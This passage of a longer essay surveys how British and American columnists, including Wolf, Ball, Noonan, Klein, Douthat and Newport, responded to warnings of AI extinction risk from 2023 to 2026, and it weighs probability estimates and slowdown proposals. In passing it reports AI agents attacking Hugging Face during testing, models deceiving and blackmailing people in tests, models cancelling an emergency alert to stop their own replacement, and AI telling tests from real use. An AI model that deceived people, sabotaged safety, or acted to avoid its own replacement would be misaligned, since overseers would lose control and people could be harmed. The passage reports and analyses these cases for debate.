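Even after the chief executives agreed, the companies still needed a way to slow down together, which many industry leaders had told Ian Hogarth in 2023 they lacked. Resident evaluators could help by showing each company what the others were doing, if they had enough access and were free to report what they saw. Amodei would still need governments to punish any company that sped up. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* (2026) expected the appeal to be ignored because the United States and China were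 committed to an arms race.

### What the columnists asked for

Only one column from the five papers has been found, and it is almost certainly Martin Wolf's in the FT. The version found is The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), dated 21 September. The summary under the headline describes slowing innovation as hard, "both practically and politically", but "the right decision". This is good evidence of Wolf's conclusion but doesn't show how he reached it.

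Even so, it suggests that his position had changed since June, when he wanted governments to regulate AI but expected them to fail. By September the industry's leaders were asking for a slowdown, and he supported it, though he still expected trouble. The treaty with China that he had proposed would still be needed if only American companies slowed down.

There is almost no record of columns in the other four papers. Searches of the Guardian and the Telegraph found no column text from these months, and only general searches covered the Times and the Observer. The papers can hardly have ignored the story. In October the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* about how little questioning he had found in "all the column inches" on Coxon and Hubinger. The lack of results from the Guardian is the most puzzling because its articles are free, so a paywall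 can't explain it.

The opinion pieces that can be read come from magazines, websites and newsletters outside the five papers. In the UnHerd article on Sobel's bill, the BBC Radio 4 presenter Timandra Harkness called attempts to prevent self-improving AI "futile" and wanted the government to strengthen the country's infrastructure instead. A fire at one electricity substation had closed Heathrow, and a brief air traffic control failure had caused chaos that week. She argued that if simple maintenance failures could do this, a superintelligent machine was the least of Britain's worries.

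Harkness's remedy would be worth adopting even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Her conclusion doesn't follow, though, because a country that a small fire can disrupt is also an easier target for a hostile AI. She also doubted that AI could kill everyone, since humanity had survived plagues, famines, ice ages and nuclear bombs. Unlike a hostile AI, none of those could pursue a goal or counter people's efforts to survive.

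In *If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren't We Acting Like It?*, published in Byline Times, Kyle Taylor (2026) asked why anyone was treating AI as a race when nobody knew where it ended or why they were running it. Taylor thought readers could not dismiss the warnings as "the ravings of technophobes", because they came from people who had built the systems. On his own website, the British commentator Andrew Doyle wrote that he thought the comparison between Coxon and the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines that threatened their wages, was flawed. He thought Coxon was almost certainly right about how worried people in the industry were.

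Niall Ferguson, the historian whose work on the AI race Wolf had used in June, was suspicious of the sudden consensus. In *AIpocalypse Now*, published on his Substack, Ferguson (2026) joked that once everyone starts talking about an issue, the chance of a rational decision about it falls to zero. He had a point, because Amodei published four days after Coxon's post and his rivals endorsed him almost at once, which left little time to consider how a global slowdown would work. Ferguson still expected AI to enable the next great terrorist attack, financial crisis and pandemic, and possibly the next world war.

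Two other newsletter writers thought people were afraid of the wrong thing. In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, Jonathan Cook (2026) blamed the super-rich, who he said had already wrecked the planet and now had a new tool. This is close to Kenan Malik's earlier argument about who controls AI. But Cook also wrote that a superintelligence would probably care no more about people than people care about ants or spiders. If he is right, taking AI away from the super-rich would not be enough to remove the danger.

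M. F. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, argued that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. Robbins's example was King Æthelred, who responded to a Viking army in 1009 with three days of national prayer. But the Viking threat was real. The Vikings burned Oxford, and within five years the king had fled to Normandy, so the story is a better example of a useless remedy than of an exaggerated threat.

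### What a 10% risk would justify

Many of those who wanted action argued that governments must step in because the people who build AI, who know it best, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and nobody would accept such odds from any other product. ControlAI made this argument in support of Sobel's bill. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, reported with some irritation that the American senator Bernie Sanders had told the BBC's Newsnight that only a "moron" would fail to listen when the experts were saying this.

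About eight billion people are alive, so a 10% chance that all of them die over the decade gives an expected 800 million deaths, or 80 million a year. That is more than now die each year from all causes. The average is only a way of comparing this risk with others, since on Hubinger's estimate either everyone is killed or, more probably, nobody is. For one person, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly the chance that someone in Britain in their mid-sixties dies within a year.

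Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI is going to cure every cancer and a slowdown delays the cure by one year, about ten million more people will die, or 0.125% of the world's eight billion people. The slowdown still saves more lives than are lost to the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points.

| Chance of extinction in ten years | Expected deaths | How much of the risk the slowdown must remove |
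|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | One-eightieth |
| 1% | 80 million | One-eighth |
| 0.1% | 8 million | More than all of it |

If Hubinger's estimate is right, slowing down is an easy decision. If it is ten times too high, slowing down is still worthwhile, provided it meaningfully reduces the risk. If it is a hundred times too high, more people would die waiting for the delayed cure than the slowdown could save. This calculation includes only people alive today, and someone who also cares about future generations would accept a slowdown for a much smaller reduction in risk.

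Some people in the industry expect AI to do far more than cure cancer. Hassabis has forecast that it could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Disease kills roughly 55 million people a year, so if he is right, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. Someone who accepted both his forecast and Hubinger's estimate of the risk should still favour a year's delay if it removed at least about 7% of that risk.

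None of this shows which action to take. A slowdown that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save an expected 80 million lives but leave a 9% chance that everyone dies. Nobody who believed that number could regard the slowdown as a solution, so Hubinger's estimate supports something closer to Sobel's ban than to Amodei's slower pace. However, a British ban would bind Google DeepMind's London staff but not laboratories in California or China, and it might barely change the probability unless other countries copied it.

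People may also accept the sum and feel nothing. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, published in Prospect, another magazine outside the five papers, the philosopher Sasha Mudd drew on Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what humans can make and what they can imagine. She wrote that a photograph can show a ruined city but not the extinction of humanity. People can picture the mushroom cloud of a nuclear war or the morgues of a pandemic, but losing control of a superintelligence is an abstraction, described to the public in probabilities.

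Mudd was replying to a New York Times editorial that was confident society could restrain a dangerous technology "once it decides to". She thought those words hid the difficulty, because a society first has to believe in the danger. This may be why Coxon's post had more effect than years of estimates. Readers could picture a named young man giving up his job.

### How much the estimates are worth

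The calculation is only as reliable as Hubinger's 10% estimate, which Geoffrey Hinton called "not unreasonable" on Newsnight on 9 September. But Hinton has also said that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). His own remarks support this, since the recent range Axios gave for him, 10% to 20%, is hard to reconcile with his remark "My intuition is, we're toast", which Garton Ash had quoted in August.

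Other people's guesses vary even more widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, and Musk has said about 20%. Yann LeCun, who has since left Meta to found his own company, thinks extinction by AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They could not differ this much if they were all measuring the same thing with a method that worked.

The estimates also do not always refer to the same outcome. Axios reports that Amodei put the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. ControlAI gave the same range for the chance that AI "ends all human life" and attributed it to the heads of AI companies in general. If Amodei was the source, ControlAI presented his estimate of catastrophe as an estimate of extinction and attributed it to other executives as well.

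Ball complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number. It seemed "plucked out of thin air", he wrote, "which is not how probabilities work". He is right that interviewers should have asked. They could have asked Hubinger how likely he thought superintelligence was by 2036, how likely it was to have goals nobody intended, and how likely people were to stop it. Multiplying the answers would have shown which step his 10% depended on.

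But Ball was too strict about probability. People put odds on events that have never happened, such as the result of next year's election, and a number can express how strongly someone believes something even when there are no past cases to count. The problem with Hubinger's number is that nobody can check it. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them. Hubinger has made only one forecast, and humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't show that he was wrong, because he thought survival was the most likely outcome.

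So 10% is a poor measurement of the danger but fairly good evidence of what Hubinger believes, and it would be a mistake to ignore it. A sceptic might think there is only a one-in-twenty chance that people like Hubinger are right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. That still implies a 0.5% chance of extinction, or 40 million expected deaths, which is well above the level at which a slowdown could outweigh a delayed cure for cancer.

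That reasoning is flawed because it would work for any prophet of doom who could persuade a listener to accept a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. The American political scientist John Mueller (2026) collected examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and many people expected chemical weapons to do it. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war.

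Mueller's examples are a good reason not to defer to eminent people. They are weaker evidence against Hubinger, who thinks humanity will probably survive, than against people who were certain of disaster. Fear of poison gas may also have helped prevent the predicted disaster, since each side expected the other to retaliate. A reader has to look at AI systems and the arguments about them to decide whether to give Hubinger's warning one chance in twenty or one in a thousand. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 concluded, according to Axios, that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Coxon and Hubinger could both agree with that, because they were talking about what companies would build next.

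### Ball on forecasters inside the industry

Ball wrote the most developed British case for scepticism that autumn in two magazines outside the five papers, first in The New World on 14 September and then in Prospect on 7 October. According to the summary above the first piece, working in AI makes people less reliable commentators, and most of their predictions have been wrong.

Ball's best evidence was a CNN interview in which Coxon, asked to explain how AI could cause human extinction, pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. Ball wrote that he could have made up that story himself, with no inside knowledge. Forlini similarly complained that Coxon named no dangerous project, produced no emails and proposed no law. This is a serious weakness in the argument from insiders. Someone who has worked on pre-training may know how fast the next model is improving or which safety tests the company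 skipped. That knowledge would be valuable, but it is no special help in predicting how a superintelligence would behave or whether governments could stop it.

Working in the industry can also distort judgement. Ball argued in Prospect that Silicon Valley had come to believe its own myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand. On this view, Hassabis's promise to end disease and Hinton's fear of extinction both come from the assumption that their technology is the most important thing in history. Ball noted that drug developers react to Hassabis's forecast with "thousand-yard stares". These jobs may also attract people who are already worried about AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of safety concerns, so it is not very surprising that a head of alignment there is frightened.

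Ball cited Coxon and Hubinger but called them "mere foot soldiers". That is fair to Coxon but slightly understates the role of Hubinger, who ran a research team on the problem they were discussing.

The claim that insiders' predictions have mostly failed is the weakest part of his case. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, his second long essay on the subject that year, the Dutch historian Bregman (2026) argued in November that the insiders have mostly been right. He had spent years agreeing with critics who said that AI was a con and would not improve, but he now thought they had been wrong for a decade while the people he had laughed at kept being right.

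Bregman is clearly right about how capable AI would become. Many of the frightened experts expected rapid progress and got it, while the writers who called chatbots glorified autocomplete did not expect it. That record supports the first step in the argument for extinction risk, that AI may come to exceed humans. It gives much less support to the last step, because someone can accurately predict what models will be able to do and still be wrong about whether they will kill anyone. Bregman also chose which experts to credit after seeing whose predictions had come true. Many insiders have promised things that never arrived, and Ball was thinking of them.

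In Prospect, Ball wrote that "the real counter-argument" was about framing rather than numbers. He had already used the Hugging Face attack as an example. Newspapers reported that the model had "gone rogue", like a "silicon serial killer", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had lacked proper security and that its staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball thought the companies' talk of "agents" made AI sound like a virus or the weather, and let the people in charge avoid blame.

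He is right about the blame, and a court should be more interested in OpenAI's security than in the model's character. As a reply to Hubinger, though, Mitchell's account is not very reassuring. If a leading laboratory tested a powerful system without proper security and did not notice what it was doing, an off-switch helps only if someone is paying attention, and a more capable system would give that person less time to use it. Careless companies are part of the danger for anyone who fears extinction. Ball, who wanted urgent laws on AI, could have supported a legal duty to test models securely without believing in the apocalypse.

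Ball wanted those laws to deal with fraud, sexual images of children, stolen copyright and deepfakes. He adopted a suggestion from Jack Stilgoe of University College London that talk of extinction works as a smokescreen for such harms, whether or not anyone intends it. That is possible, but there is a small piece of evidence against it. In September, two days after Coxon's post and at the height of the panic, Britain's medicines regulator called for better rules on the AI tools doctors use to take notes and read scans.

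### Pitcher on the money

The veteran journalist George Pitcher (2026) gave a simpler explanation in *AI alarmism is all too human*, published on his Substack on 17 September. Whenever AI falls off the news agenda, he wrote, somebody from the industry announces that it will kill us all. He argued that investment follows attention, so "it pays them to have the scare stories out there". He agreed, uncomfortably, with Donald Trump that there was too much alarm about AI, and he asked for calm. In Ireland, Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, similarly thought that apocalyptic ideas served the industry's pursuit of capital.

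Pitcher's theory did not predict that month's events well. AI was still on the agenda when Coxon posted. The Hugging Face attack was still news, Garton Ash had recently published his essay on an AI Hiroshima, and Sobel had introduced his bill the day before. Money did not obviously follow, either. Scott (2026) reported in *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* that chip shares fell 5.9% in a single session after Amodei called for a slowdown. Ingham (2026) reported in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* that OpenAI had put off its stock market flotation until 2027.

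A one-day fall in chip makers' shares doesn't prove him wrong, because shares fall for many reasons. OpenAI may have had other reasons for waiting, and investors could dislike a slowdown and yet be excited by a machine powerful enough to end the world. Still, a company that only wanted to attract capital would have been wiser to publish the frightening part and leave out the request to slow down.

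The usual answer to Pitcher is that people who resign give up the money. Coxon left one of the best-funded companies in the world and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". According to The Washington Times (2026), he said that executives expressed their fears in private but toned them down for the press. Someone who leaves such a company loses his salary and usually his unvested shares, and any shares he keeps could be worth much less if governments take his advice. Hinton left Google before speaking freely, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, so it is difficult to see any of the three as promoting his former employer.

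This answer covers only the people who left. Hubinger, Amodei, Altman and Musk all kept their positions, and a slowdown might even suit them, because common safety standards can protect established companies from newcomers who can't afford to meet them. This cynical theory is better than Pitcher's because it explains why a rich company would ask for rules as well as attention. It doesn't fit Hubinger very well, though, because telling the public that his own employer's product might kill them is an unlikely way to protect its market share.

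Coxon's resignation also proves less than his admirers wanted. It is good evidence that he was sincere, which Ball had granted from the beginning, writing that both Coxon and Hubinger had acted in good faith. But it doesn't show that he was right, since people have given up careers for beliefs that turned out to be false. The best answer he had for CNN was still an incident that had already been widely reported.

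## What American columnists wrote over the same years

Three and a half years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist and podcast host, was asking AI researchers why they built something they feared. Klein (2023) published *This Changes Everything* on 12 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter. He began with a remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, and invited readers to "live, for a few minutes, in the possibility that he's right".

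Klein's main evidence that this might end badly was a 2022 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of disaster was 10%. The question covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so the figure is an estimate of existential risk. When John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt wrote in the Sunday Times two months later that half of researchers gave a 10% risk of human extinction, they were probably using the same survey and leaving out the part about loss of control.

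In his own conversations with researchers, he often asked why they carried on if they thought calamity so likely, and many felt a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world. Ian Hogarth, writing in the FT a month later, reported more ordinary motives, such as wanting a place in history and believing that one's own company would handle the technology best. Motives affect what might stop these researchers, because someone who races for fear that a rival might win could welcome a rule that binds everybody, while someone who thinks this intelligence ought to exist would not.

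Klein wanted people either to adapt much faster or to make an enforceable collective decision to slow AI down, and he was not sure that doing both would be enough. He was more specific that July on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He preferred telling companies what they had to achieve before they could release a product to telling them "We're going to slow you down", which he thought was weak politics. His example was interpretability, the ability to explain what happens inside a model. Klein thought campaigners could win a requirement so strict that the major systems of the day would fail it, because their makers didn't know how to meet it.

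Klein's rule is a cleverer idea than a six-month pause because it would last until the engineers understood their own product, while a pause ends on a fixed date, whatever anyone has learned. The rule would still have been very demanding in 2026. That September, Olson (2026) noted in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, that Dario Amodei had admitted researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Like any check before release, Klein's rule would also not cover a model that a company was still testing, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

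### Roose as reporter and columnist

In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote about a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist and former presidential speechwriter, gives the fullest free account of his column in *A Six-Month AI Pause?* She writes that Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", an idea from the psychologist Carl Jung. It told him it wanted to be free and powerful, and might want to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear codes. It also said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, and he couldn't sleep afterwards.

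Chatbots tend to give dark answers when asked about their dark side, so the transcript is no better as evidence of a murderous machine than the Bing conversation that alarmed Jonathan Freedland in the Guardian. Roose drew a more careful conclusion from it. He worried that such systems would learn to influence their users and persuade some to do destructive things, and might eventually become able to carry out dangerous acts themselves. The first half of that worry doesn't require the chatbot to want anything, since a lonely person could act on its advice even if there was no intention behind it.

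Three months later Roose reported the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement as news. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reports that OpenAI's executives were proposing cooperation among the leading companies, more technical research into language models, and an international safety body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Sam Altman also supported making developers of the largest models register for a government licence.

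These were OpenAI's remedies, and a news report is no evidence that Roose agreed with them. A columnist who also reports can check what executives tell him and hears about it early, but his own view is harder to identify. A reader who remembers that "Kevin Roose wrote that AI could kill us all" may be remembering an accurate report of someone else's warning.

### Douthat and the hour-long interview

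Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the same paper, approached the subject through stories and history. In *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, he retold the fable that opens Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A tribe of sparrows decides to find an owl egg and raise the owl to help build nests and watch for predators. Only one sparrow suggests thinking about how to tame an owl before bringing one home. The fable illustrates why that thinking should come first, but it assumes that the owl will grow stronger than the sparrows. Whether AI will become more powerful than humans is one of the main points of disagreement.

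In April 2025, Douthat argued in *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive* that the digital age was forcing humanity through a "bottleneck" that threatened "cultures, customs and peoples". His examples included students who struggle to read more than a paragraph and a film industry that struggles to compete with TikTok. Cultural forms such as the novel can die out without anyone being killed, so despite its headline, the column would not belong in a list of warnings about extinction risk.

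The following month he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had just published the *AI 2027* scenario. Douthat (2025) opened *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* by asking how fast the AI revolution was really happening, and whether people would merge with "some kind of machine god" or be destroyed by what they had made. He also asked when Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational.

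The *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* episode *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* lasts just under 59 minutes, which at an ordinary speaking pace is nearly 9,000 words, or about nine newspaper articles. According to its published chapter list, Douthat reached the effect on jobs after four minutes. A chapter called "But wait, how does this make society richer?" begins less than three minutes later, and by the tenth minute he and his guest were discussing robot plumbers. A columnist quoting *AI 2027* could only have told readers that this step looked doubtful, while Douthat could raise the doubt with a man who had helped write it and follow up on his answer.

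A podcast also lets a columnist return to an argument with a new guest, which is harder to do in a weekly column. The paper can then publish several pieces from one conversation, as the New York Times did here with the recording, an edited transcript and, the next day, a newsletter. The newsletter, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025), gave readers three reasons for taking the forecast seriously.

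The newsletter is better evidence than the interview of what Douthat believed, because an interviewer can spend an hour drawing out a prediction of doom without accepting any of it, and most of the words in the transcript are the guest's. Guests who talk well also have an advantage in interviews. Kokotajlo had spent months thinking about his scenario, and a host without technical training can spot an evasive answer much more easily than a wrong one.

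Klein used his podcast in the same way. A few days after his column of March 2023, he spoke to the journalist Kelsey Piper about GPT-4. The Ezra Klein Show's *Freaked Out? We Really Can Prepare for A.I.* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on human exams. GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, against about the 10th for GPT-3.5, and in the 88th on the law school admission test, against the 40th. It also beat 77% of people on the theory test for advanced sommeliers. These scores are good evidence that AI was improving fast, but little evidence of whether it would be dangerous.

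By March 2025 Klein was less sure that anyone was preparing. He interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, and told listeners that people from the laboratories and the government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive. This made the subject more urgent than it had been two years earlier, but Klein worried mainly about how little the government had planned for.

Klein returned to extinction that autumn, when he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky on The Ezra Klein Show after the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The episode notes include the questions of what makes Yudkowsky so certain and why he thinks he hasn't persuaded more people. Those are good questions for Yudkowsky, who is far more confident than most people who fear AI. In 2026, Philip Ball wanted somebody to question Evan Hubinger about his estimate in the same way, and an hour-long interview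 is an obvious place to do it.

In 2026 Klein discussed government again, this time with the policy writer Dean Ball. *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, an article in the conservative American magazine Chronicles, complained that the two men were preoccupied with whether the state or the market should control AI. It argued that this would no longer matter once a superintelligence existed, because such a machine would use its power as more intelligent beings always had. That may be true once the machine exists, but governments and companies will decide whether anybody builds it, so someone who fears it should care a great deal about which of them is in charge until then.

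Douthat's position remained harder to classify. In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, Douthat (2026) compared the present to the early 1500s, when Europeans had reached the Americas but didn't yet know whether they had found a few islands, a route to China, an unknown continent or somewhere supernatural. He used the comparison to keep every possibility open, "from the moderate to the eschatological", meaning the end of the world. The comparison is more frightening from the point of view of the people already living in the Americas. Many of them died of diseases that the newcomers brought unintentionally, which is fairly close to how people who fear superintelligence expect humans to die.

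### Friedman on a common enemy

Thomas Friedman, who writes about foreign affairs for the New York Times, focused more on governments than on the technology. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, he predicted in 2025 that AI would make the two countries compete fiercely and, with equal energy, cooperate more deeply than they ever had. "They will have no choice," he wrote. He had spent time in China looking at its plans for AI, and he told a colleague on the New York Times opinion podcast *Tom Friedman's A.I. Nightmare* that the technology could become a "nuclear bazooka" unless the two governments learned to trust each other.

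One person can carry a bazooka, so the comparison suggests that Friedman was thinking about who might get hold of AI at least as much as about a system with goals of its own. His next major column on the subject, the New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), supports this reading. It appeared in May, a week before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Beijing, and Friedman suggested that the meeting could be the most significant between the two countries' leaders since Richard Nixon met Mao Zedong in 1972. A newspaper in Oman also ran the column, as *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR*. Friedman listed AI with climate change, pandemics and the spread of nuclear weapons as problems too large for any one country, and argued that time had run out to deal with AI's power to attack computer systems.

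His remedy stayed the same while the danger he described became more specific. He was urgent about cyberattacks, which are at worst a catastrophic risk rather than an extinction risk. He also called AI a "new AI species we have conjured up", a phrase that would suit a column about losing control of AI.

Rival governments can also agree more easily on fighting hackers. If a criminal gang can use AI to shut down a bank in Shanghai or a hospital in Chicago, both governments lose, and neither gives up any advantage by helping to catch the gang. Slowing AI development is harder, because each government would have to hold back something it wants and trust the other to do the same. Washington and Beijing could carry out Friedman's programme in full and still race each other to superintelligence. In the FT a month later, Martin Wolf proposed an AI disarmament treaty between the two powers, which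 was aimed at the harder problem.

### Noonan's retreat from a pause

Peggy Noonan posts her paywalled Wall Street Journal columns on her own website. She wrote her first full demand for a halt at the end of March 2023, the week of the pause letter. She thought the letter's six-month pause was far too short. "Pause it for a few years," she wrote, and "hold a World Congress."

For evidence she relied on other people's alarm, citing Roose's sleepless night, Henry Kissinger's question about what would happen if nobody could fully control the technology, and Geoffrey Hinton's remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. But her own argument was about the character of the people making AI. Meta had known that Instagram was toxic for some teenagers and changed almost nothing, she wrote, and the same sort of people would now set the moral limits on AI. She concluded that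 AI "will be as benign or malignant as its creators".

Noonan had good reasons to distrust the companies, but her conclusion doesn't follow from the warnings she quoted. The pause letter said that not even the creators could understand or control these systems. If that is right, a company run entirely by good people could still build something malignant. Her argument works better for a danger she mentioned less, which is that a few people could use obedient machines to become even more powerful.

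RealClearMarkets' *Contra Peggy Noonan, There Are No Business "Gods"* (2023) argued that technology companies rarely stay on top for long. Apple's 1980 flotation was the biggest since Ford's, but less than 17 years later the company was close to bankruptcy. Michael Dell, who ran a rival computer maker, said the best thing would be to close it and return the money to shareholders. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that today's technology bosses will rule for ever, but it is much less reassuring about extinction, because a company that leads only briefly could still release something that nobody can withdraw.

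Noonan compared AI with the millennium bug in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real*, written about a week after OpenAI sacked and rehired Altman in November 2023. In 1999 people feared that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000, but the computers kept working. Noonan thought this had taught everyone the wrong lesson, and that people were now accepting AI as passively as they had accepted social media. She allowed that the remedies "may have saved the day" in 1999. If they did, the millennium bug is an example of a warning that worked, and it doesn't support columnists who cite it to mock predictions of doom.

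Most of the evidence in that column came from a New Yorker profile of Hinton. He described a "frustrated AI" from early in his career, a computer with a robot arm that couldn't make sense of a pile of blocks and knocked them all over the table. "Frustrated" was Hinton's interpretation. The anecdote shows a machine finding an unwanted way round a problem, which doesn't require feelings.

Hinton also said that nobody would stop AI, because countries were competing and China wouldn't hold back. Noonan thought this was an excuse, and asked whether Americans would hunt children for sport if the Chinese started doing it. A country might gain a great deal from AI and would gain nothing by hunting children, but Noonan had found the weak point in the argument. If the winner of the race is likely to die along with everyone else, there is little to gain by winning, and competition with China is a poor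 reason to go first.

Noonan's next warning was about money, and it assumed that humanity would survive through the decade. In a passage quoted in Boat Against the Current's *Quote of the Day* (2025), she predicts that the cost of unemployment caused by AI will force a debate about sharing the industry's profits, and that this debate will be one of the great political battles of the late 2020s.

By February 2026 Noonan was more frightened and had less to suggest. In *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, she described people standing on a beach, watching an enormous wave and wondering which way to run. She relied on two essays by people in the industry. One was by Matt Shumer, an AI executive and investor who said that AI could now do his job. The other was a 19,000-word article in which Amodei reported that models had deceived and blackmailed people in tests, but said that biology worried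 him most by far. Noonan added another employee's claim that, in one test, most models would cancel an emergency alert needed to save the life of an executive who planned to replace them.

That is better evidence than Hinton's robot arm, since it concerns modern systems and the problem of shutdown, though the researchers had staged the situation. Noonan was also shrewd about its source, noticing in Amodei's essay an undercurrent of "Ya can't say I didn't tell ya!", a warning that passes the responsibility to the reader. But she no longer called for the World Congress or the pause. The column ends in "awe and a resigned terror", and with the thought that the land may be flat in every direction. It is odd that she stopped asking for a halt as the evidence became stronger, unless she had come to agree with Hinton that no one would impose one.

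Noonan was still writing about AI after Coxon's resignation. In *The Case for a Historic Wave* (2026), her column before the midterm elections, she listed it among the voters' troubles as "another dollop of existential dread". Three weeks earlier, on 15 October, she had devoted a column to it, partly in response to a Google executive's warning of serious incidents starting in 2027. The line under the headline described this as "11 weeks away", but that was only the time left until 1 January, and a first incident in December 2027 would also have fitted the warning.

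In the October column Noonan asked what AI had been invented to do. She remembered a host in Kansas who set the air conditioning to freezing on a mild summer morning, "because we can", and thought AI had much the same origin. The benefits were real, she wrote, but they covered up a will to power and a desire for wealth. Her example of the risk was an attack that would keep Chicago's electric grid from fully working for months. Many people might die in such a catastrophe, but Chicago would survive. Her suspicion of AI's makers had hardly changed since 2023, but the danger she feared from the technology had become more concrete and somewhat smaller.

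### Americans who doubted it

The Wall Street Journal also published a humorous attack on the subject, in the same season as Noonan's column on the millennium bug. The Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted it without a byline. The writer joked that the paper-clip scenario was coming true, except that the world was filling up with predictions of AI doom instead of paper clips. The writer also argued that people barely heard from experts who didn't talk about existential risk, such as Yann LeCun of Meta, for the same reason that Hollywood doesn't make films about planes that land safely.

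The column's serious argument was about testing. An electric switch has to work millions of times in places where failure does little harm before anyone puts it in a nuclear power station. AI would similarly have to work reliably at recommending television programmes and predicting drug side effects before people let it launch missiles or engineer new life forms.

This is a sensible description of how careful engineers behave. But it depends on people deciding when AI is ready, and in a race they may decide too early. It also depends on a system behaving the same way in important jobs as in trivial ones. A switch works the same way in a power station as in a garden shed because it can't tell them apart, but a capable AI might be able to tell a test from real use. By 2026, testing itself had also caused accidents.

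The writer then made the less familiar argument that humanity is doomed anyway, because the solar system won't last for ever. If nothing can travel faster than light, the writer argued, people's only likely hope of surviving elsewhere is for AI to carry their genes or thoughts to new worlds. Even if this is right, it is no reason to hurry, because the sun has billions of years left and a ten-year delay to make AI safer would make almost no difference.

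Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton sociologist who occasionally writes columns for the New York Times, approached the subject by explaining the technology. Dorf on Law's *AI v. J.D* (2026), a post on an American legal blog, recommended her column of 30 June 2026 as a clear explanation of why language models are not even supposed to be intelligent. She began with some very silly AI mistakes. Such mistakes are a good reason not to trust a chatbot with a legal brief, but they are a poor guide to the most that AI can do, because a system that fails at a task a child finds easy may still succeed at one that defeats an expert.

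After Coxon's resignation the doubters became more political. On 24 September Coulter (2026), in *The Secret’s Out*, a column for The American Conservative, argued that AI was a long way from being able to exterminate the human race. *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, in the Daily Wire, also a conservative outlet, treated Coxon's warning as a sales pitch for regulation. It noted that he had told Fox News that an arms race would be disastrous and that countries had "no other choice but to cooperate internationally". Coxon certainly wanted regulation, but he may have wanted it because he believed the danger was real.

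Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes guest essays for the New York Times, made the most carefully developed sceptical case. In June he attacked an Anthropic report, "When A.I. Builds Itself", which suggested that AI might be getting closer to designing its own successor. Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes him calling the report "a classic of the form". In September, the day after Coxon and Hubinger spoke out, he argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knew how to create a superintelligence or whether one was possible. He wrote that making language models larger would not be nearly enough, and that the idea that they would improve themselves was a trope futurists had been selling since the 1960s.

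An idea's age is not evidence against it, and people had talked about flying for much longer before anyone did it. Newport had a stronger argument when he said that several new inventions might be necessary, but he gave no reason to think they would take long. One reader replied that the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Progress on a test may not carry over to the real world, but anyone who says that many distant steps remain needs to explain why so many earlier ones came in quick succession.

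Newport still wanted someone to intervene in the companies. He thought their belief in superintelligence made them reckless, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race worry less about the damage they do along the way. He compared OpenAI's experiment before the Hugging Face attack to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a competition. He expected more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carried on this way, and thought all of it was avoidable.

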